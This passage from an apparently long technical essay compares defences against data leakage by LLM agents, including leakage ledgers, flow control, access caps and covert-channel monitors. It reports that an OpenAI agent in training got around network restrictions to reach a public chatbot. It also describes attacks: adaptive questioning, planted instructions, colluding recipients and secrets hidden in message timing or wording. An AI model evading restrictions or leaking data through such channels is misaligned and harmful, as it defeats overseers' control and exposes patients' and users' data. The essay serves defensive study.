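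The ledger lowered the task completion rate by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. It could only release a message in full or block it, so once the budget ran low, it blocked messages that the task needed. It also failed to keep every run's leakage below 4 bits because some of its estimates were too low, so a run could exceed the budget while its estimated total stayed within it.

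OCELOT with the rule-based labeller completed more tasks than AgentDAM with a ledger on all five benchmarks, and leaked less. Since neither system used OCELOT's trained labeller, the improvement came from the rest of the design, particularly the option to release a coarser version of the data. The trained labeller raised task completion by another 9.4 points on the researchers' benchmark because it blacked out fewer details unnecessarily.

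CaMeL, the flow-control system that plans before it reads any untrusted data, also kept every run below the cap. But it completed only 49% to 67% of tasks across the benchmarks, compared with 89% to 93% for OCELOT. CaMeL either releases a detail in full or withholds it.

A separate test used sessions of up to 50 steps. Cumulative leakage exceeded 4 bits between steps 18 and 24 under AgentDAM and two filters that judged each message separately, and near step 45 under RTBAS, another flow-control system. Under the first three, leakage grew at a roughly constant rate of about 0.2 bits per step. A leak of that size makes an observer only about 15% more likely to guess correctly, so it is easy to overlook in a single message.

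OCELOT's leakage levelled off at about 1 bit because it released each necessary detail once, in its coarsest useful form, and repeating that detail revealed nothing new. It completed 82.6% of these long tasks. CaMeL leaked only slightly more but refused 58.3% of them.

OCELOT keeps one budget for all recipients, so recipients who share what they receive do not each get a separate allowance. This reduced the damage from collusion but did not eliminate it. An attacker guessed the secret in 1.2% of cases when controlling one recipient, 6.8% with four and 11.9% with eight. With four recipients, the rate was 12.4% for CaMeL and between 33.6% and 71.5% for the other defences.

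### Weaknesses in the OCELOT evidence

Xie and Li built their main benchmark from the same rulebooks that determined OCELOT's charges, its training examples and whether a task counted as complete, which gave OCELOT an advantage. As a check, they had people label 200 runs of a realistic agent without using the rulebooks. On these runs, OCELOT's leakage doubled to 0.61 bits and its completion rate fell to 85.4%, but it still did better than the other systems on both measures.

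The leakage figures are estimates by language models. A more capable model, or a person who knows the patient, might infer more from the same messages. When the stronger pair of models tried to guess the secrets, the charges covered the true leakage in 92.1% of cases, below the target of 95%. On the 200 human-labelled runs, coverage was 89.4%.

If such errors were independent, all ten charges in a run with ten releases would be high enough only 44% of the time. The total could still be safe, because the shortfalls averaged only 0.06 bits and other charges would usually be higher than necessary. OCELOT also estimates each message's leakage a second time and rejects the message if the second estimate exceeds the charge by more than a set margin. With that margin included, coverage rose to 95.3%.

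The comparisons with other systems also need caution. CaMeL and RTBAS have no setting for partly trusted recipients, so the researchers made both systems treat such recipients as untrusted, which probably caused extra refusals. The paper cited for AgentDAM presents a benchmark for measuring leaks by web agents, so the monitor the researchers tested under that name may be largely their own. The fall from 52.6% to 7.2% is still informative because both figures come from versions of the same monitor, but it doesn't show how an established product would perform.

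Another experiment shows how much OCELOT depends on correct labels. When the researchers removed the rule that treats unlabelled pieces as highly sensitive, 14.3% of runs leaked more than 4 bits, even though the ledger still checked the total before every release. That check can miss a leak if the ledger counts a sensitive detail at too low a value.

OCELOT also requires a lot of preparation. For each type of task, an expert drafts a rulebook, the team tests it on at least 100 realistic runs, and attackers spend at least 20 hours looking for leaks it misses. If no rulebook fits a task, OCELOT can only black out or omit sensitive details, within a small budget. The checks are fairly quick, typically adding 0.2 seconds to a message and making a run about 18% longer.

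The budget also covers only one task, so protecting a patient whose case comes up repeatedly would require a total that carries over between tasks.

### NIMBUS and secrets that leak slowly

Passwords and access keys are a simpler case, because almost no recipient should learn any part of them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies agents that hold such credentials while reading untrusted text. If each reply reveals one character of a password, no single reply looks like a password. The paper's monitor, NIMBUS, scores each reply in bits and adds up the scores over the conversation. It starts removing suspicious parts of replies when the total reaches 90% of a set budget, and blocks replies once the budget runs out.

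The researchers tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations. Each had 20 turns, of which four to eight leaked a little. With a budget of 10 bits, it detected 90% of the attacks, on average at turn 9. Llama Guard, a language model that screened each turn separately, detected 12%. Planting fake credentials and watching for them in the replies detected 6%, and searching for the exact secret detected none.

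With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for NIMBUS runs from about 78% to 97%. This interval accounts for chance but not for differences between invented attacks and real ones. The paper reports that NIMBUS blocked nothing by mistake, but all 50 conversations contained attacks, and the harmless test set the paper describes consists of 1,000 separate prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about long, honest conversations, in which small scores could add up to a false alarm.

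NIMBUS calculates its score with a trained model called a critic, which receives the reply, the real secret and 16 decoys. The score is

log₂ 17 + log₂ p,

where *p* is the probability that the critic gives to the real secret. If the reply contains no clue, the critic gives each of the 17 candidates the same probability, and the score is 0. If the reply makes the critic certain, the score is log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits. No reply can score higher, even if it contains a complete 128-bit key.

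On average, this kind of score is a lower bound on the information in the replies, because the critic may miss a clue and only has to pick the secret out of 17 candidates rather than all possible keys. A total of 10 therefore means roughly that at least 10 bits have leaked, but enforcing a 10-bit budget requires knowing that no more than 10 have. OCELOT's charges are meant to err on the safer side by overestimating the leak. The workshop abstract of *Caught in the Act(ivation)* says that NIMBUS "enforces" a budget, but in the full paper Chauhan and Revankar call the score a practical signal and claim no hard limit.

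The ceiling also means two replies can add at most 8.18 bits to the total, so with a budget of 10, NIMBUS can't act before the third reply. The researchers rely on other detectors for large leaks in a single turn. The attacks that NIMBUS missed came early in conversations that ended before the total was high enough. Lowering the budget would catch more of these but might block more honest conversations.

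NIMBUS keeps a separate total for each conversation, so it has the same weakness as a threshold monitor that resets each session. It also scores only the agent's written replies, so a secret sent in a tool call, such as a web request, adds nothing to the total. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. They recommend scoring the inputs to each call before it runs.

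### When the budget is larger than the secret

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes another ledger, for a system in which a small model on the user's computer works with a larger model in the cloud. The private documents stay on the user's computer, and the cloud service receives only the answers. The ledger limits how much those answers may reveal, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

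The researchers planted a secret code with a million possible values and asked 48 questions designed to extract it. Without a budget, the answers contained the code 46 times. Under one version of the ledger, the code never appeared with a budget of either 4 or 16 nats.

The second result carries no guarantee. A code with a million possible values contains about 20 bits, and a budget of 16 nats allows about 23, so the system could have revealed the whole code without exceeding the budget. A budget of 4 nats, or about 6 bits, provides a meaningful limit. But without a limit, the median answer used 10 nats, so a budget of 4 would restrict at least half of all answers. For any short secret, a budget small enough to protect it may leave too little room for useful answers.

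### Does leakage build up during a conversation?

Running totals are most useful if agents leak a little at a time. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) tested whether a long conversation is more dangerous than a single question. In one scenario, an agent represents a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a claim. It has the patient's record and an instruction not to reveal the family's medical history. Another language model plays the insurer and plans each question from the earlier answers.

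This adaptive attacker obtained the family history in up to 75% of conversations. An older method, which asked single questions with no memory of earlier ones, succeeded in 15% with the same number of attempts allowed. In a second scenario, about scheduling job interviews, the older method never succeeded, while the adaptive attackers succeeded in 35% to 55% of conversations. Each scenario used only 20 people's records, so 75% means 15 conversations, and most of the agents ran on the same model.

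These results show that persistence helps attackers, but not necessarily that small leaks added up. In the paper's example, the attacker asks polite questions about risk factors until the agent mentions a fatal heart attack on the mother's side of the family. That single reply contained the secret, so a check on each message could have stopped it without a running total, if the check recognised family history.

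The researchers' test with mental-health conditions comes closer to gradual leakage, because the attacker could also succeed by guessing the condition from clues. In one conversation, the agent mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression. One version of the attacker identified the condition in 70% of conversations, but it also guessed wrongly for every patient who had no condition.

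Even a simple count of turns might have helped. Honest conversations took two to five turns, while in one test the risk from an attacker with a long-term plan was highest after 10 to 20. A limit on turns would have done less against an attacker who reacted to one answer at a time, because the risk from that attacker was highest at the start.

Evaluations from the second half of 2026 give less support to the idea that leaks accumulate. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), researchers followed 970 exchanges between agents for up to 20 turns and recorded when each protected fact first came out:

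| Turns | First disclosures | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60% of the 311 first disclosures came in turns 2 and 3, and the researchers found no sustained accumulation afterwards. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that the average leakage rate differed by less than 5% between short and long tasks for most of the agents tested. In *Loose Lips* (2026), the leakage rate stayed between 0.023 and 0.026 however many turns the conversation had. An instruction to protect privacy made a much larger difference in that study, cutting leakage by about 61% with almost no effect on the agents' work, but planted text may override such an instruction.

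These findings don't rule out gradual leakage, because the studies measure different things. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* counts the protected facts revealed, whereas the OCELOT experiments estimate what an observer could infer from many messages together. An observer's guesses can keep improving after the agent stops revealing new protected facts. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) counts each disclosed item once per conversation, much as a threshold monitor would, so it also leaves out what an observer could infer.

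The amount of data the agent can reach also matters. Das and colleagues gave the agent one person's record per conversation, so there was little left to leak once the secret was out. The hospital's agent can open 50,000 records, and its total could keep growing for months. Tests with a handful of secrets therefore can't show how well a cap on distinct patients would work.

Early disclosures are a serious problem for cumulative monitors in short conversations. Two thirds of the first disclosures in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* happened by the end of turn 3, while NIMBUS took an average of nine turns to detect an attack. An agent that handles a few very sensitive facts needs a good check on each message, supplemented by a running total.

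### Monitors that follow an agent's actions

Some monitors keep a history of an agent's actions but no running total. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes AlignmentCheck, which prompts a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The model sees the names and inputs of the tools but not their results. This prevents text planted in the results from reaching the model, but the model also can't determine whether a search returned one patient or 500.

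*Tether* (2026) applies flow control to agents that run terminal commands. A monitor often can't determine exactly what a command will read or write before it runs, and running it to find out could already send data out. Tether therefore overestimates what each command may do and tracks every place a secret could have reached, including temporary files. This causes some false alarms but avoids missing the flows it tracks.

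AI companies have started to monitor sequences of actions internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions. OpenAI then restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

An incident that September shows why response time also matters. An OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI also found similar cases whose seriousness the system had underestimated.

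At one new record a second, the hospital's agent could open 9,000 patients' records in two and a half hours, nine times as many as a cap that blocks access after 1,000 patients would allow.

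## When does counting do better than flow control, and when worse?

Flow control would not have stopped that agent, because the agent had permission to open every record. But if the agent had started emailing the records to a stranger, labels would have blocked the first email, while the cap would have let it send 1,000 patients' records.

### Four cases from the hospital

Suppose the hospital uses both flow control and its cap of 1,000 patients per account in 30 days. Flow control lets a record go only to hospital staff and the patient, but a declassification rule also lets staff send it to the patient's insurer.

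| Case | Threshold monitor | Flow control |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk opens 2,500 records a day for no good reason | Stops the clerk at 1,000 patients | Allows every opening |
| Someone emails one record to an outside address | Allows it | Refuses it |
| An agent sends 10,000 patients' records to their insurers, who don't need them | Stops the agent at 1,000 patients | Allows every message |
| A clerk photographs records on the screen | Misses the photographs but limits how many records the clerk can open | Misses the photographs |

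In the first case, the clerk may read each record, and only the total is wrong.

Flow control does better with the outside email, because opening one record is normal and the fault lies in the destination. The hospital could separately cap the number of records sent to outside addresses at zero, but that is just a flow rule. The hospital would also have to recognise the record in the email, whereas a label stays attached when a program translates or summarises the text.

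The messages to insurers all satisfy the declassification rule, so only a running total can limit them. Counting patients would not limit a series of yes/no answers about one patient. That would require a leakage budget.

Neither defence detects the photographs, but the access cap still limits the loss to 1,000 patients in 30 days, because the clerk has to open a record before photographing it. The cap would not help if a thief took a backup disk, since the thief would read the records without going through the monitor.

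### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a system can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. The monitor has access only to what has happened so far in this one run, so it can enforce a rule only if any violation can be detected at a definite point in the run and nothing later could undo it. Such a rule is called a safety property.

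A cap is a safety property. Let D(r) be the set of patients whose records an account has opened during a run r, and let the cap be |D(r)| ≤ 1,000. D(r) can only grow as the run continues, so a run that has reached 1,001 patients can never comply again. With a rolling window, the count can fall, but the account has still broken the rule in an earlier window. Basin (2012) gives access rules that depend on past behaviour as an example of safety properties.

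Noninterference is different because it is defined by comparing several runs. Suppose one program emails the digit 0 to an outside address every evening, while a second emails the same address 1 if a certain patient has an infection and 0 if not. On an evening when the patient has no infection, both programs send 0, so a monitor that watches only their actions must treat them the same way. Yet only the second program reveals anything, because it would have sent 1 if the patient had been infected.

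*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced that term for rules about a program's whole set of possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider note that rules about individual runs cannot express secure information flow.

Stopping some of a program's runs can even create a leak. Suppose a program sends 0 or 1 at random, regardless of whether the patient has an infection, so the message reveals nothing. If a monitor blocks the message whenever the digit doesn't match the patient's status (1 for infected, 0 for not), any message that gets through reveals the status, even though the original program could have sent the same message. A cap doesn't have this problem, because if all of a program's runs comply with the cap, the runs that remain after some are blocked also comply.

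Researchers can check noninterference before a program runs if they have a suitable model of the program. Clarkson et al. (2014) proposed two logics that can refer to several runs at once, and built a prototype checker for part of one of them. A large language model would be hard to check this way because its possible runs are so numerous and hard to describe.

Run-time flow control therefore enforces a substitute for noninterference. A common one treats everything a program writes after reading a secret as if it contained the secret. A monitor can check this rule within a single run, but the rule causes label creep and would block even the first program's harmless 0 if that program had read the patient's record. Explicit secrecy, which tracks only copied data, would allow the 0 but would also let the second program reveal the infection.

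Unlike flow control, a counter can enforce its rule exactly, but that rule isn't quite what the hospital wants. The hospital wants to prevent theft, and during an implant recall an honest clerk can reach the same count as a thief. More accurate counting would not distinguish the two, whereas better labels and smaller contexts can bring flow control closer to noninterference.

### The case for labels

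The best argument for flow control is that nobody has to decide how many stolen records are acceptable. Under a cap of 1,000 patients in 30 days, a thief using one account can take the records of about 12,000 patients a year, while a strict label allows none. Splitting the theft among ten accounts doesn't help the thief, because the label applies to every account in the same way.

Flow control also needs no estimate of a normal workload. It applies the same rule to a clerk however busy the month is, and it sets no allowance that honest work could use up.

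These advantages depend on correct labels and on checks at every exit, including those that are easy to overlook. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, because an agent can hide data in a link's address. It also suggests allowing tools that read from the open web only when everything the agent passes to them is public, since even a search query sends data out. Microsoft's experimental flow control for GitHub Copilot's command-line program doesn't yet cover every tool, and a tool without a policy could be an unguarded exit.

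### The case for totals

The best argument for counting is that a hospital can't function if it forbids every flow a thief might misuse. Once the help desk has permission to open any patient's record, only a cap on total accesses limits how often someone uses that permission.

A supporter of flow control could answer that the permission is too broad. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may reveal a social security number only if it belongs to the patient named in the user's request. The hospital could similarly let a clerk open a record only during a call from that patient. This would stop idle browsing at the first record rather than the thousandth.

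But the rule is unreliable if clerks can log calls that never happened, since each false entry permits them to open another record. Other staff can't work under such a narrow rule. An emergency doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient, and the clerk handling the implant recall needs thousands of records at once. I therefore expect narrower permissions to reduce the hospital's need for a cap but not remove it.

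A total also limits the damage from mistakes in the labels. If an administrator enters a stranger's address as an insurer's, flow control will allow every record sent there under that rule. The cap doesn't depend on that entry, so it will still stop the account at 1,000 patients.

### Can Data Flow Control express a total?

Data Flow Control, a system from Columbia University, goes further than comparing labels. Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, describes rules about which database rows may contribute to each row of an answer. For example, the hospital could require every published statistic to cover at least 20 patients:

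```sql
SOURCE patients
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT patients.id) >= 20
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

If a researcher asks for the average cost of each diagnosis, the system removes any diagnosis with fewer than 20 patients and returns the rest. A rule can also apply to the whole result of one query. In Summers's example, the system cancels an insertion if the total expenses exceed a limit. The hospital could use the same feature to reject any search that returns more than 100 patients.

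These rules count within one query. The published system doesn't keep a total across queries, which Summers leaves to future work. It would therefore allow someone to retrieve all 50,000 records through 500 searches that each return 100 different patients. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), also from Columbia, points out that such rules also allow someone to query two totals whose difference reveals one employee's expenses.

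A partial remedy already exists, because a rule can read other tables, including information about the user's session. If another program kept each account's running total in a table, a rule could compare that total with a cap. But that program would then be doing the threshold monitor's job, including preventing two simultaneous requests from using the same remaining slot under the cap.

The system's lack of memory is connected to its speed. Data Flow Control rewrites each query so that the database checks the rule while computing the answer, without storing a list of the rows behind it. On standard test queries in five database systems, this added almost no time on average. DataLawyer can apply rules across queries, but Summers puts its slowdown at more than 100% for all queries. DataLawyer's own tests found a smaller slowdown for policies it could quickly rule out. A cap on distinct patients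 requires storing only their identifiers, so adding one to Data Flow Control might add much less overhead than DataLawyer's more general rules.

In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) point out that a sequence of queries can break a rule that no single query breaks. They propose starting with thresholds that, once broken, stay broken whatever queries follow. For instance, if a rule requires the smallest value used so far to be above 10, a value of 8 breaks it permanently. A lifetime cap on distinct patients also stays broken, but a limit on an average may not, since later values can bring the average back within it.

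*Environment Steering* extends Data Flow Control to agents. It stores the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results in tables, and treats each new call as a proposed row. Before the call runs, the system checks the rules against everything stored so far. In principle, a rule could count the patients whose records the agent had already read. But Summers and colleagues describe the system as limited to individual queries. They leave multi-step flows to future work and don't test a count of this kind. If the tables covered only one task, the count would also restart with each new task.

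The experiments do show one advantage of rules about individual flows, since a refusal can include guidance on what the agent may do instead. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, an agent using the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. With each of nine other defences, either many attacks succeeded or the agent completed few tasks. The task success rate also depended on the response to a violation. Compared with no defence, ending the task lowered the rate by 36.2%, a general warning lowered it by 10.5%, and a message naming the broken rule and the permitted sources raised it by 6.5%.

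If an agent tries to reveal the wrong patient's details, a flow-control system can direct it to the right record. A threshold monitor can't give such useful feedback, because an agent that has reached its cap can only wait or ask for a higher one.

The attack result is less certain than the rules. Some AgentDyn attacks put a hostile instruction in the same document as information the agent needs, so a rule can't separate the two by source. For these attacks, the rules relied on a language model to judge whether the text contained instructions. Another language model wrote most of the rules from a few examples that the researchers had corrected. Rules that were too strict reduced one model's success on a different benchmark.

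### Labels that tell the counter what to count

A counter at an exit needs information about whose data a message contains. DAPLab, the Columbia laboratory that develops Data Flow Control, notes that output filters and DLP checks can catch some sensitive values but can't establish how a total or summary was produced. Labels can supply this information if they name the sources as well as the permitted readers.

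Let L(m) be the set of patients whose records may have influenced message m. When a program combines two pieces of data, it takes the union of their sets. For each outside recipient, the monitor stores a set S of patients whose data it has already sent there. It allows a new message only if the flow rule permits it and

|S ∪ L(m)| ≤ T.

A message about ten patients adds ten to this count, and further messages about the same patients add nothing. At Desjardins, such labels would still have identified the customers after the thief's colleagues copied customer data to the shared drive. A counter on the thief's computer could then have counted the customers in the files he compiled, if every program involved had kept the labels.

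Data Flow Control doesn't yet provide this continuity. DAPLab's list of future work includes applying the same rules when an agent copies data to an intermediate table and later moves it on.

Label creep would cause overcounting. If an agent reads 40 records in one context and writes a sentence about one patient, the sentence's label includes all 40. A statistic would also add every patient it covers to the count. The combined monitor therefore works best for individual records in small, separate contexts, and a privacy budget is better for statistics.

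### A budget for each exception

Another combination puts a cap on each declassification rule. Suppose the help desk opens 25 records a day but normally sends only two patients' records a day to insurers. That is 60 patients in 30 days, so the hospital could cap this rule at 80 per 30 days. Sending out all 50,000 records under the rule would then take about 18,750 days, or 51 years, compared with 1,500 days under the general cap of 1,000. The rule's cap can be much tighter because it covers only one kind of release, while the general cap covers everything the help desk reads.

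The rule could also limit how much the hospital reveals about each patient. If insurers may ask yes/no questions about a diagnosis, the hospital could allow 4 bits per patient in addition to the cap of 80 patients. Together, the limits would restrict how many patients a thief can learn about and how much the thief can learn about each.

Twenty rules with a cap of 80 patients each would together allow 1,600, so the hospital would also need an overall cap. It would also have to stop an attacker from using up the budget with pointless releases, which would block legitimate ones. Robust declassification helps with this because it prevents a stranger's text from triggering a release.

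OCELOT, which combines rulebooks with a ledger and completed more tasks than CaMeL, is the closest tested example of this approach.

### Channels outside both defences

A permitted message can carry hidden data. Suppose an attacker controls the hospital's agent, which is allowed to send appointment reminders to an outside company. A reminder could look ordinary while its wording, formatting, length or sending time encodes other data. Computer scientists call this a covert channel. A label check would allow the message because the flow is permitted, and a patient counter would count only the patient with the appointment.

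*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor meant to make covert channels too slow to be useful. It can rewrite messages in a standard form and release them at fixed intervals. It also combines labels with counting. One component blocks sensitive data that is marked with its origin, and a ledger limits how many suspected hidden bits can go to each destination, using a budget that refills over time.

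Metere doesn't claim that such a monitor can stop every leak. An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Some channels also can't be closed without making messages less useful. The average brightness of a picture can carry information, for example, but making every picture equally bright would ruin many of them. The monitor therefore allows only a few levels of brightness, which reduces the leak but doesn't stop it.

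A slow channel is more dangerous when the secret is small. At one bit per message and 100 messages a day, sending the 10-bit diagnosis codes of all 50,000 patients would take 5,000 days, but sending one patient's code would take only ten messages. A rate limit can therefore protect the database as a whole while giving little protection to a particular patient.

With every defence switched on, Metere's monitor removed all measurable capacity from each tested channel except picture brightness. Metere works for the company behind the monitor and built both the defence and the test attacks, so other methods of hiding data might get more through. The default settings left several text channels open because closing them could alter legitimate messages, but the monitor still flagged the tests that used them.

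Statistical checks on messages have a limit similar to the one that prevents monitors from enforcing noninterference. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that messages can match an honest agent's expected pattern exactly and still reveal private data, whereas restricting their format can limit the leak. If the hospital's agent could send only one of 16 standard replies, the content of each reply would carry at most 4 bits, though its timing might add more.
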